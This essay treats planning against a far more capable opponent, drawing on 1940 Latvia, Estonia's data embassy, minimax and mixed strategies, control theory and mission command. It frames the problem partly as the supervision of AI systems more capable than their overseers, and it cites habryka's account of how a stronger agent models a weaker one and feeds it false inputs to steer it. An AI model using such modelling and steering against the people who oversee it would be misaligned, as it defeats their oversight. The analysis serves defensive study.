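# Delegates, backups and fallbacks in planning against a far more capable opponent

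## What it means to face a far more capable opponent

Planning against a more capable opponent is a problem common to strategy, game theory and AI safety. The weaker side has to act against an opponent that can out-think it, predict much of what it will do and find moves it never considered. The opponent may be a person, a state, a chess program, or an AI system more capable than the people who supervise it. One proposal is that the weaker side should rely on delegates it trusts to use their own judgement, backups that work independently of each other, and less ambitious plans prepared in case the first one fails, rather than try to perfect a single plan.

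### A small state prepares for occupation

Imagine a small state that expects a much stronger neighbour to occupy it within the year. It cannot win a war. The neighbour's intelligence service also reads the government's messages, so anything ministers write to their generals or ambassadors reaches the neighbour's capital by evening. The government still has some months, some money and some friends abroad, and must decide how to use them.

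The Baltic states faced this problem in 1940. On 17 May the Latvian government gave special powers to Kārlis Zariņš, its envoy in London, to use if "in case of war" it could no longer reach its diplomats. Deksnis (2016), in *Latvian Exile Government Proposals*, describes this as the only step the government took to ensure that someone could still speak for it abroad, and a very late one, since additional Red Army contingents arrived on 17 June. Soviet intelligence had already stepped up its search for people in the Baltic states who might resist. Deksnis does not report that Soviet intelligence was reading Latvian cables; that detail comes from the imagined case.

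Estonia, which has 1.3 million inhabitants and a 294-kilometre border with Russia, is now preparing for a similar danger. *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026) describes how officials intend to run the state's digital services from abroad if an attack destroys its data centres or an army occupies the country.

### Capability and resources

The neighbour in the example has more resources than the small state, namely soldiers, money and land, but the capability gap is only its superiority at predicting, planning and acting. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, drew a useful distinction: wealth lies outside an agent and intelligence inside it, so a change of surroundings alters the agent's wealth but not its intelligence. The same reader admitted that the line can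 blur, as it does in code-breaking. A stolen codebook is a resource, but it helps the neighbour predict better, so it widens the capability gap until the small state changes its ciphers.

Chess nearly isolates a difference in capability, because both players start with the same pieces. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), an online essay, takes this idea to its limit. It defines one agent as "strictly more competent" than another, regardless of their armies, if it can predict with little effort everything the other will do, including how the other will respond to the attempt to predict it.

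No real opponent fully fits this description, but it shows why a capability gap differs from a shortage of soldiers. A government with too few soldiers can still reason correctly about what will happen and pick the best of its bad options, but one facing a cleverer opponent cannot fully trust its own reasoning, because the opponent may find a flaw it has overlooked.

The size of the gap depends on where the contest takes place. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. A neighbour that dominates the small state's roads and telephone lines may have much less control over a server hall in Luxembourg.

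### Why the moves surprise and the result does not

A club player facing a modern chess engine can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict the engine's next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue to explain why. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict its move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move, so a weaker player cannot always predict it. Vingean uncertainty is the resulting state of mind, in which someone is less confident about a more capable agent's exact actions but more confident about their outcome.

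The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out the choices of a character much cleverer than the author. The worry is older than the name. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, opens with a 1960 remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who expected learning machines to develop strategies that would baffle their programmers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the term to Yudkowsky's 2015 writing, though his 2008 essay already contains the idea. That essay gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a strange city. Even without being able to predict any of the turns, the visitor can predict that they will reach the airport, provided that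 the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

This unpredictability differs from randomness, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose a player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, such as 5% each if there are 20 legal moves and the player has no reason to favor any of them. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's forecast for each move is the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose the game against Deep Blue and win the game against RandomBlue.

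The two programs differ in what a surprising move implies. Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates that the move gives it a better chance of winning than any other legal move. If it plays a move that the player thought very unlikely, the player should conclude that the move is stronger than it looked and that the game is going worse than it seemed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is good news for the player. Ministers facing a far more capable neighbour should reason as they would against Deep Blue. When the neighbour does something that looks foolish, such as pulling a division back from the border, they should first ask what they have missed. Real states do blunder, and this inference is only as sound as the belief that the neighbour is far more capable.

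In Yampolskiy's formal version of the argument, nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. His proof is that if a person could predict all the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than human.

That result is narrower than it first appears. A chess player can foresee an obvious recapture, and Yampolskiy himself allows in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the result to prediction without machine aid, and a club player may predict an engine's moves very well by running a second copy of it. In a simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, the weaker side may already know the best play, in which case no opponent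 can surprise it with a better move. Predicting a decision also does not provide the means to copy or stop it. A government without tanks might predict a tank column's route exactly and still lose to it.

Confidence about the result can also be misplaced, because it depends on knowing what the opponent wants. Deksnis judges that the Latvian president, Kārlis Ulmanis, never considered that the Soviet Union would annul his country's independence. According to a statement in his interrogation records, Ulmanis believed that the treaty admitting Soviet bases left Latvia free to run most of its own affairs. He was wrong about the Soviet Union's goal, and skill at predicting its individual moves would not have made up for that mistake.

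Some preparation is still possible. Arbital notes that an observer may be more confident about an agent's intermediate steps than about its goals. Whatever the neighbour's final goal for the small state, it will probably want the telephone exchange. The ministers can prepare to lose the exchange without knowing when, how or why the neighbour will take it.

### Fixed plans, policies and delegates

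The government might begin with a fixed plan, a sequence of actions that it chooses in advance and carries out whatever the neighbour does. For example, the cabinet drives to the port on the first night and sails on the second. If the neighbour has read the messages, it sends a ship to wait outside the harbour.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. For example, the ministers might plan to sail if the port is open, fly if it is closed, and cross the land border if the airfield is gone too. A fixed plan is a policy whose actions don't depend on events, so the best policy is at least as good as the best fixed plan. But a policy is hard to write, because the ministers have to think of the situations first.

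A delegate is an agent, human or AI, to whom the government gives a goal and the authority to choose its own actions. Zariņš, for example, could issue binding orders to most Latvian missions, manage their money and property, and dismiss envoys, and the government did not prescribe how he should respond to particular events. This freedom mattered within weeks, because the government sending orders from Riga that summer was a puppet of the occupiers, and Latvian diplomats refused to comply. A fixed instruction to obey Riga would have given the Soviet Union control of the legations.

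Delegates can be cyber defenders as well as diplomats. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, published by Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, proposes giving the country's cyber defenders legal authority in advance, subject to court review, so they can act in the short time an attacker leaves them.

### Backups, fallbacks and triggers

A backup is a second means to the same end, in place at the same time as the first. Estonia keeps a copy of its state records on servers in Luxembourg, including the population register, the land register and the text of its laws. The government calls the site a data embassy. OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world* explains that it is outside Estonian territory but under Estonian jurisdiction. If a fire destroys the machines in Tallinn, officials can still consult the land register by using the copy.

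A fallback is a different and usually less ambitious course that a government prepares in advance and adopts once its first course has failed. A state that can no longer hold its territory may still keep its legal existence, its embassies and its money abroad. Estonia's plan to run essential services from other countries if it is occupied is a fallback, because it is meant to keep the core of the state working after the government has lost control on the ground.

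The foreign servers are a backup while the government is still in Tallinn and has only lost a data centre, but they become part of a fallback once it has fled, because its aim has shrunk. The ministry's proposal starts from this smaller aim. The law would list the functions that the country cannot lose without endangering lives, finance, public order or government itself, and officials would "rehearse the fallback for each".

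A trigger is the condition that switches a plan from its current course to the fallback. In the Estonian plan, occupation is a trigger. The Latvian trigger of 1940 required a war and a loss of contact, and it was harder to tell whether it had been met than its drafters perhaps expected. Soviet troops entered on 17 June without a war, and the foreign minister could still telegraph Zariņš to tell him about it. No formal order to use the powers ever came, but Zariņš took up the role anyway.

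The Latvian case is a clear example of a delegate, though it is weak evidence that appointing one changed the outcome. Deksnis writes that the foreign service was the only Latvian state institution to survive legally intact, but he credits the legal survival of all three Baltic states to the refusal of the United States and its main allies to recognise the annexation. Estonia's diplomats benefited from the same refusal, even though they seem never to have received comparable powers.

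### The thesis and its premises

Delegates and backups cannot beat a perfect policy, which is by definition at least as good as any alternative. If sending powers to an envoy in London were the best thing to do, the perfect policy would include it. The case for delegates and backups depends on which policies the weaker side can find, and whether it can tell when it has found a perfect one.

A little notation makes this exact. For any strategy s, let u(s, r) be the result for the government when the neighbour makes reply r. The worst-case guarantee of s is the result it secures even if the neighbour replies as well as possible:

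V(s) = the minimum of u(s, r) over all possible replies r.

Against a strictly more competent opponent, habryka concludes, the best the weaker side can do is roughly to choose by this standard, which game theorists call minimax. But the government cannot calculate V(s), because it does not know all the replies. It can only calculate V′(s), the minimum over the replies it has thought of. The minimum over part of a list is never lower than the minimum over the whole, so V′(s) ≥ V(s). Even if the government scores every listed reply correctly, the replies it leaves out can make the strategy look safer than it is, but never more dangerous.

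Careful optimisation can make this worse. Suppose plan A scores 90 against the worst reply on the government's list and plan B scores 60, but a reply that nobody listed would bring A down to 0 and B down to 50. The government chooses A without seeing this risk, because its calculation covers only the listed replies. Searching many plans for the highest V′ tends to favour those whose fatal reply is missing from the list. More analysis lengthens the list, but in an open-ended contest it cannot show that the list is complete.

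The thesis is that a side facing a far more capable opponent cannot reliably find the best plan or know that it has found it, so it should prefer arrangements that still give a tolerable result when its analysis is wrong. Delegates, backups and fallbacks are candidates for such arrangements. Long chains of steps are poor candidates, because a plan that needs all its conditions to hold fails if any one of them is false. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes this argument about AI companies.

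But the government chooses its delegates and backups using the same incomplete list, so they don't automatically deserve trust. The case for them assumes that surprises are certain, delegates stay loyal, backups fail independently, and a first failure is survivable.

Estonian officials already plan as if surprises were certain. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026) reports that Allan Allmere, an adviser at the justice and digital ministry, told Politico that no country can foresee or remove every risk and that a base for rebuilding the digital state has to survive. If a government could rule out surprises, a good fixed plan would work just as well and probably cost less.

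Loyalty is harder to secure in advance. The envoy must still want what the government wanted after months of silence, while the neighbour offers him money or threatens his relatives. If he gives in, the neighbour can use every power the government gave him.

Whether copies fail separately depends on what they have in common. Estonia is building its applications on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and a state platform. Cerulus and O'Regan report that the Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026, which hit companies and governments worldwide, showed why states need more than one supplier. If the same stolen password opens both copies of a register, the second copy gives the small state little extra protection.

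A fallback is useful only if someone survives who can adopt it. Latvia lost its territory in 1940 but kept its legations. If the Soviet Union had been able to close the legations on the same day, nobody would have been left to act on the envoy's instructions.

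## How a stronger opponent defeats a fixed plan

A fixed plan can fail because too many things have to go right, or because the opponent knows what is coming. A more capable opponent makes both problems worse.

### Plans that need every condition to hold

Suppose the cabinet of the small state plans to escape by sea. The plan works only if a warning arrives in time, the ministers can gather, the road to the port is open, the port is working, a ship is waiting, its captain agrees to sail, the strait is clear and a foreign harbour lets them land. Each of these eight conditions looks safe, with a probability of 0.9. If they are independent, the probability that all eight hold is

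0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

A plan made up entirely of likely steps is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed.

The answer depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If one storm would close the road, the port and the strait together, the failures overlap and the plan is more likely to succeed. Its probability of success ranges from 0.2, if the failures never overlap and so add up to 0.8, to 0.9, if all eight conditions fail on the same occasions. A critic can also misuse the arithmetic to make any plan look hopeless by cutting it into more steps, unless each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

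Unlike a storm, a neighbour can choose its target. Suppose it can interfere with one of the plan's eight conditions, each of which has a 0.9 probability of holding. For seven of them, interference lowers that probability only to 0.8, but bribing the captain lowers his to 0.1. The plan still succeeds about 34% of the time if the neighbour picks a condition at random, but only about 5% of the time if it picks the captain. With the captain bribed, the ministers would escape only one time in ten even if they made the other seven conditions certain.

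The neighbour spends the same money in both cases. The odds fall from 34% to 5% because of its skill at finding the weak condition, which is part of the capability gap. The ministers' estimate of 0.9 for the captain may have been accurate for years in which nobody tried to bribe him. Each step they add to the plan gives the neighbour another possible weakness to look for.

### How prediction becomes control

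An opponent that can predict the ministers does not have to rely on finding a weak condition. habryka defines a "strictly more competent" agent, which is the extreme case, and also describes what an opponent has to do in practice. The opponent gathers information about how the other side works, builds a model of it, and runs the model many times to see how it behaves. It then searches the situations it can create for one in which the model reliably does what the opponent wants. If it can create only a few situations and the target behaves deterministically, the opponent can try them all. Otherwise it needs something like gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps.

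In the imagined case, the neighbour learns from the government's messages that ministers trust their ambassador more than their generals. It works out how the ministers would react to various false alarms and finds that a report of mines in the strait would make them travel by road to the land border. It feeds that report to the ambassador and waits at the border.

habryka calls this "diagonalizing" against the weaker side. The word comes from the mathematician Georg Cantor, who showed that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Given any list, he built a new sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The earliest use for agents that habryka could find is by Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, where it means nearly the reverse. There, an agent simulates whoever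 is trying to predict it and does the opposite of what the predictor concludes, which requires enough computing power to run the predictor.

A fixed plan takes no inputs, so false reports can't change it, whereas a policy responds to events and can therefore respond to faked ones. The fixed plan is harder to manipulate in this narrow sense, but the neighbour doesn't need to steer the ministers because it already knows their route and departure time.

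Speed adds to the stronger opponent's advantage. habryka's *Paranoia* (2025) describes the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who spent 30 years studying who wins dogfights. Boyd described a pilot as repeating a loop every few seconds: observe, orient, decide, act. The winner is the pilot whose moves are hard to see and understand, and who acts before the other has decided what to do next. A government with a fixed plan goes through this loop once, before the crisis starts, while the neighbour can go through it every hour. Reacting doesn't help if the government is too slow, because the situation will already have changed.

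### Three defences and what they cost

habryka proposes a defence for each step of the model. Removing hostile agents, such as spies in the ministry, deprives the opponent of the information it needs to build a model. (He labels this as an obstacle to sampling, but his description fits the earlier step.) Behaving unpredictably forces the opponent to sample the model many more times. Refusing information that the opponent can tamper with leaves it fewer inputs to search through.

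All three have serious drawbacks. His example of removing hostile agents is the American loyalty screening that President Truman ordered in 1947. Innocent people suffer in such purges, and even a correct accusation is hard to prove. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for spying in 1953 amid widespread protests, but the government did not publish the decoded Soviet messages confirming that Julius had belonged to a spy ring until 1995. habryka also warns that a leader who purges too hard may be left with only the most competent schemers.

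Refusing information means losing true reports along with false ones. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, habryka stopped listening to the US Centers for Disease Control because he couldn't tell which of its scientists were good, though he was sure many good ones still worked there. He also retells the story of Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst who found evidence of about 600,000 enemy combatants in Vietnam. The agency accepted the military's figure of 299,000, and a superior later told Adams to go along with the team or resign. Accepting only official numbers may protect a government from planted reports, but it also leaves the government unable to correct the official number when it is wrong. As a less drastic precaution, one reader of habryka's later essay suggested reasoning from suspect information separately and limiting what those conclusions can influence.

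As an example of unpredictability, habryka cites President Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything, including use nuclear weapons. A critic replied that this was a threat rather than an attempt to escape prediction, and habryka admitted that he wasn't very happy with the example. Another reader made the more serious objection that if the opponent can predict everything, an erratic act will be just the act it wanted. Hackers push computer systems into odd edge cases, and con artists persuade staff to break protocol. This reader advised anyone in that position to do fewer kinds of things, choose inaction where possible and stick to protocol.

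That advice contradicts the advice to be erratic, and which is better depends on the source of the unpredictability. A minister who acts on impulse may surprise himself and still be predictable to a neighbour that has studied his impulses. Tossing a coin would avoid this problem, because the result doesn't depend on his impulses.

### Whether both sides can predict each other

If the small state could predict its neighbour equally well, the threat might cancel out. habryka uses rock-paper-scissors to argue that it can't, because two players can't both perfectly predict each other and play the winning reply. If the first foresees rock and plays paper, and the second foresees paper and plays scissors, then the first player's prediction was wrong.

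The contradiction arises because each player acts against the other's prediction. Mutual prediction alone would not cause it. habryka's first version of the proof made the stronger claim that any two agents predicting each other would fall into an infinite regress and violate the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. habryka rewrote the argument after a reader objected that it is often possible to predict a particular program, and that a problem arises only if one side sets out to falsify the prediction.

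Two programs can predict each other correctly even when each does so by simulating the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that does this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program and copies its action. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain has a chance ε of stopping at every level. It therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or nine if ε is 0.1. Every level returns "cooperate", so both programs predict correctly.

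Even opponents can predict each other if they predict odds rather than moves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two players who know each other's source code and want opposite things. If both programs are deterministic, they run into habryka's contradiction. The paper instead gives the players an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, and answers some of them at random. The players can then reason about each other without contradiction, and they always end up in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

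The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person determined to avoid prediction is unpredictable in principle, since they can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that this assumes both sides have time to finish. How much calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does, and nothing guarantees that both can do enough. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor finishes, and fails if only the avoider does. Outguessing is therefore a contest of calculation, and a government that tries to outguess a more capable neighbour should expect to lose. Lewis and Richardson set aside the option of escaping prediction by letting a random device choose.

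### A coin that no opponent can beat

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. Here, the neighbour wins a point if the choices match, and the government wins a point if they differ. If the government's choice is fixed and the neighbour knows it, the neighbour can match it and win every round.

Now let the government toss a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its average result is 1 − 2p if the neighbour plays heads and 2p − 1 if the neighbour plays tails. Its worst-case guarantee is the lower of the two:

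V(p) = min(1 − 2p, 2p − 1) = −|1 − 2p|.

The government's worst-case average score is highest at p = ½, where it equals zero. If the government uses a coin with p = 0.6, it loses an average of 0.2 points a round to an opponent that notices the bias. With a fair coin, the government can publish the odds in advance, and even an infinitely intelligent neighbour will win only half the rounds on average.

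John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, and each player has a mixed strategy (a set of odds over its possible moves) that secures at least that value on average, even if the opponent knows the odds. habryka makes an exception for this in his proof, conceding that two players who successfully diagonalize each other must both be playing minimax. He says the exception applies to games that have a Nash equilibrium, but rock-paper-scissors also has one if the players may randomise.

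In matching pennies, the weaker side can find the best plan and know that it is the best with a line of algebra. This is a serious counterexample to the thesis that the weaker side can do neither. It needs no delegate, backup or fallback, and the opponent gains nothing from being more capable.

The coin has to be real, though, because people are bad at imitating one. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories built relay machines that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched their choice in between. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise, it played at random. In *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing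 machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both machines in software. They also wrote a predictor that searches the whole game for repeated patterns, and report that it usually beat people, but give no figures.

Current AI systems are better than people at finding such patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs whose play followed patterns. The leading models of late 2025 won more often than the people. The researchers also used an automated search to find short programs that reproduce each group's play. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way than the best one for humans.

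But language models are no better than people at hiding their own patterns. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies in which one option carried a larger prize. In equilibrium a player's odds depend on the opponent's prizes, so the models should have chosen that option half the time, however large its prize was. When the prize was eight times the base amount and the models could reason before answering, they chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies, much like the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. An opponent who expects this can hold them to the lowest prize almost every time. With smaller prizes, Gemma 4 seemed to choose evenly, but it had picked whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies, and Foster kept swapping the order. A random number generator made the models much better at following odds that Foster gave them,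 but most remained exploitable when they had to choose the odds themselves. A government that delegates its choices to an AI would therefore have to supply the odds as well as the random number generator.

### Where the protection runs out

A mixed strategy guarantees only the value of the game, which may be low. If there are ten ways out of the country and the neighbour can watch three, ministers who pick one at random escape 70% of the time, but they never escape if it can watch all ten. Choosing at random stops the neighbour from gaining by prediction, but it doesn't reduce the number of routes the neighbour has enough soldiers to watch. The guarantee is also an average over many rounds, and a state may get to play only once.

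Real conflicts have many stages as well. If each side chooses between two moves in every round, each round can go four ways, and ten rounds can produce more than a million different histories. The government needs the right odds for choosing its moves in each of them. A minimax strategy for such a game exists in theory, but it may be too complex for anyone to calculate.

Each stage of the plan also gives the opponent information. The ministers may toss a coin on Monday to choose between the port and the airfield, but once their cars turn towards the port on Tuesday, the neighbour knows which they chose. And because the plan fixed their destination on Monday, they can't change it in response to what they learn on the road.

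The most damaging gap is again an incomplete list of the neighbour's moves. If the neighbour can look at the government's coin before choosing heads or tails, the government's guaranteed payoff falls from zero to −1. A reader of *Paranoia* distinguished a large but known area to defend, such as a long border or all possible sequences of moves in Go, from one whose extent the defender doesn't know. Randomising works for the first kind, but in the second the government's mix of moves may be optimal only for a game that leaves out some of the neighbour's options.

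### Preparing against a predictable player

Chess is a useful middle case because both players know every legal move but neither can calculate the best one. In principle, a perfect player could be completely predictable without any disadvantage. In *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, Orton (2021) studies players who have limited time to think but can prepare beforehand.

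In Orton's model, a player studies some positions before the game using a stronger method, such as an engine running for an hour, and memorises the answers. It plays them instantly if those positions arise and otherwise plays as usual. It only has to memorise enough to reach a clear advantage, because its ordinary play should be able to win from there. How much that is depends on how widely the opponent's play scatters the game. Orton measures this by an entropy H, which is ln N if the advantage can first appear in any of N equally likely positions. In a game of at most L moves, it is enough to memorise

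L(1 − ε)e^(H/ε)

positions to secure a result of at least (1 − ε)vP. Here v is the size of the advantage, P is the probability that prepared play reaches it, and ε is a margin between 0 and 1 that the preparing player picks. Because H is in the exponent, a predictable opponent is cheap to prepare against and the bound rises steeply as the opponent varies its play. A second theorem covers the case where both sides prepare and memorising has a cost. If the stronger method would always beat a player, that player can do well in equilibrium only by playing with high entropy.

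Orton tested this with Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. The engine prepared at 50 milliseconds a move, and both sides then played at 10 milliseconds a move. The opponent chose between the engine's top two moves, with odds that depended on their scores and on a randomness setting r, measured in hundredths of a pawn. When r is 10, the opponent almost never plays a move that is a whole pawn worse, but when r is 100, it does so about 27% of the time. Preparation worked very well against a predictable opponent. As r rose to about 100, preparation became less effective and required more memorised positions. Above that level, the opponent lost more from its weaker moves than it gained from being hard to predict.

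Both sides ran the same engine, so a player can lose badly to an equal that has studied it in advance. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to other contests, because the preparing side could practise on an exact copy of its opponent and a rival state could not. For the small state, the turning point matters more than the size of the effect. A government with several escape routes of similar quality loses little by being unpredictable. If it has one good ship and one leaking boat, it must either be predictable or sometimes take the boat.

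The weaker side can randomise, purge spies and ignore suspect reports without anyone else's help. habryka acknowledges this limitation and calls the fit between his model and reality "pretty messy". Many of the strategies best suited to such conflicts depend on agreements with people who are not hostile, such as independent auditors, but his model includes only the weaker agent and the stronger one, so it has no place for an envoy in London.

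## What delegates who can react add, and how they fail

A delegate, unlike someone carrying out a fixed plan, can see what the opponent has just done before choosing the next move. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and other systems, offers a simple way to calculate how much this helps.

### Steering against an opponent

Suppose a boat has to stay near a buoy. Its position is a number x, and the buoy is at 0. At each step k the helmsman makes a move uₖ, and the opponent then adds a push wₖ of size at most 1 in either direction:

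xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, where |wₖ| ≤ 1.

The boat starts at the buoy. Suppose its owner fixes all N moves in advance, and let U be their sum. An opponent who knows the plan can push at full strength in the direction of U at every step, which leaves the boat |U| + N from the buoy. (If U is zero, either direction will do.) No fixed plan can therefore guarantee a final distance of less than N. The best plans have moves that add up to zero, and they guarantee a distance of at most N.

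A delegate at the helm can check the position before each move and cancel the error, so that uₖ = −xₖ. The next position is then wₖ, so the boat is never more than 1 from the buoy. After 100 steps, the worst-case distance is 100 under the best fixed plan and 1 with the delegate. No helmsman could guarantee less than 1, because the opponent always pushes last.

This delegate can follow a publicly known rule and doesn't need to randomize, because the opponent gains nothing by predicting the delegate's moves. A fixed plan, by contrast, does worse against an intelligent opponent than against bad luck. If each push were +1 or −1 at random, a boat on the best fixed plan would typically be about √N from the buoy after N steps, or 10 after 100 steps. An opponent who chooses the pushes can move it 100 in the same number of steps.

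The delegate's result depends on good information and enough strength. If the position reading arrives d steps late, the helmsman can at best guarantee staying within d + 1 of the buoy, because the opponent has made d + 1 pushes the helmsman hasn't yet seen. A helmsman who can move the boat by only 0.9 a step loses at least 0.1 a step to an opponent who always pushes the same way, and is at least 10 from the buoy after 100 steps. If the opponent can falsify the position reading by up to b, a helmsman who trusts it can end up 1 + b away, which is worse than tying down the rudder when b is larger than N − 1.

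Control engineers have studied such problems since the 1960s. In *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) consider disturbances that can jump to any value within known limits, without assigning them probabilities, and look for the strategy with the best worst case. They distinguish "open-loop" methods, which choose a single sequence of moves, from "feedback" methods, which choose a sequence of rules for responding to the current position. In their problem too, no controller can hold the system exactly on target, only within a region around it.

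They add that open-loop methods, which consider only fixed plans, are usually too cautious and often badly underestimate what is possible. If there are rocks 5 units from the buoy, a planner using such a method will conclude that no ten-step voyage is safe, even though a helmsman who reacts would never come near them. The ministers of the small state could likewise reject a plan that a capable envoy could have carried out.

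### Writing out every case

To get the benefit of a delegate without having to trust one, the ministers would have to write down in advance how to respond to everything the neighbour might do. Suppose the neighbour does one of four things each day, the government then responds, and the crisis lasts ten days. By the tenth day there are again more than a million possible histories (4¹⁰), each of which may need its own instruction. If every history does, the ministers would have to write 1,398,100 instructions to cover all ten days. At one minute each and eight hours a day, this would take them about eight years, whereas a delegate would have to respond only to the ten situations that actually occur.

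A complete policy is itself a plan. The ministers could in principle write a table of what the delegate would do after each history, and a clerk who followed it would do just as well. A delegate therefore adds nothing if the ministers can find a good policy, write it down and have someone carry it out.

Such a policy can also be shorter than the branch count suggests, because many histories call for the same response. The helmsman's whole policy is to steer back to the buoy. Kerrigan and Maciejowski use this kind of regularity. For systems in which effects add up, they show how to divide the possible positions into regions and calculate a short formula for each beforehand, so that the controller only has to look up which region it is in.

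Most problems are harder than this. *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains that no computer can feasibly search all possible feedback policies, so control engineers usually consider only simple ones, such as those that respond in proportion to each past disturbance. By the paper's measure, this restriction doesn't worsen the result if the engineer knows exactly how the system behaves and no safety limit interferes. Neither condition is likely to hold against a capable opponent. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on policies of this kind. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they make the calculation larger but prevent the search from getting stuck on a solution that is only the best among those near it.

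Model predictive control, the method most of these papers study, works much like a delegate. At each step the controller calculates a plan, carries out only the first move, measures the result and plans again, so it never has to work out what it would do in the many histories that didn't happen.

A table also covers only the events its authors thought of. If the neighbour does a fifth thing, such as broadcasting a forged surrender in the president's voice, the clerk will find no entry for it. A delegate who understands what the government wanted can still work out a response. This is the main reason for sending a person, and it holds only if the delegate has that understanding.

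But delegates have to think quickly, while people writing a table can take their time. In Orton's chess experiments, this difference was enough for an engine with memorised answers to beat an identical engine that had to work everything out during the game. Armies therefore drill officers in standard responses but leave them some freedom to deviate.

### Orders that state a purpose

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He told his army commanders what he wanted to achieve and left most of the means to them. German officers later called this approach *Auftragstaktik*. The U.S. Army uses it as a historical example in *Mission Command*, the manual on its own version of the idea. In August 2019, the Army announced a revised edition that drew on lessons since 2012 (Stenson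 and Crisco, 2019, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*).

Under mission command, an order explains the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to accomplish it. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a publisher's introduction to the manual, explains that subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors do, and can respond to threats and brief opportunities if they don't have to ask first. The enemy may behave unexpectedly, a road may become impassable, or a unit may use up its supplies too fast. Subordinates who can decide for themselves have the same advantage as the helmsman, because an officer who has to refer each decision to headquarters acts on information that is several steps old.

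War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, lists the manual's seven principles as competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. An army can write a mission order in an hour but needs years to build competence and trust. The Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a system in which detailed information flows up from the field and short statements of purpose flow down. Any officer who takes over must grasp the purpose at once and carry on, so killing the commander doesn't stop the unit.

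Even loyal delegates can disrupt a plan, as happened in Moltke's own 1870 campaign against France. General Karl von Steinmetz, who commanded the Prussian First Army, wanted to beat France as much as Moltke did, but he also wanted to fight his own battle. In August he moved across the path of the neighbouring Second Army, contrary to Moltke's intentions. His leading troops then started a battle at Spicheren, which the Prussians won with heavy losses, but which upset Moltke's plan to trap the French.

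### When local knowledge outweighs different aims

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a government or a company's owner, relies on an agent who knows more about the task but wants something slightly different. The agent may be an envoy, a manager or an AI system.

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled the problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever the envoy drafts has only formal authority.

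In a simplified version of their model, the government discovers its best option with probability E, and the envoy discovers his own favourite with probability e. The government's best option is worth 1 to it, the envoy's favourite is worth α on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Whoever has the last word follows the other's advice if they have discovered nothing themselves. The average result for the government is

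E + (1 − E)eα if it keeps the last word, and

eα + (1 − e)E if it gives the last word to the envoy.

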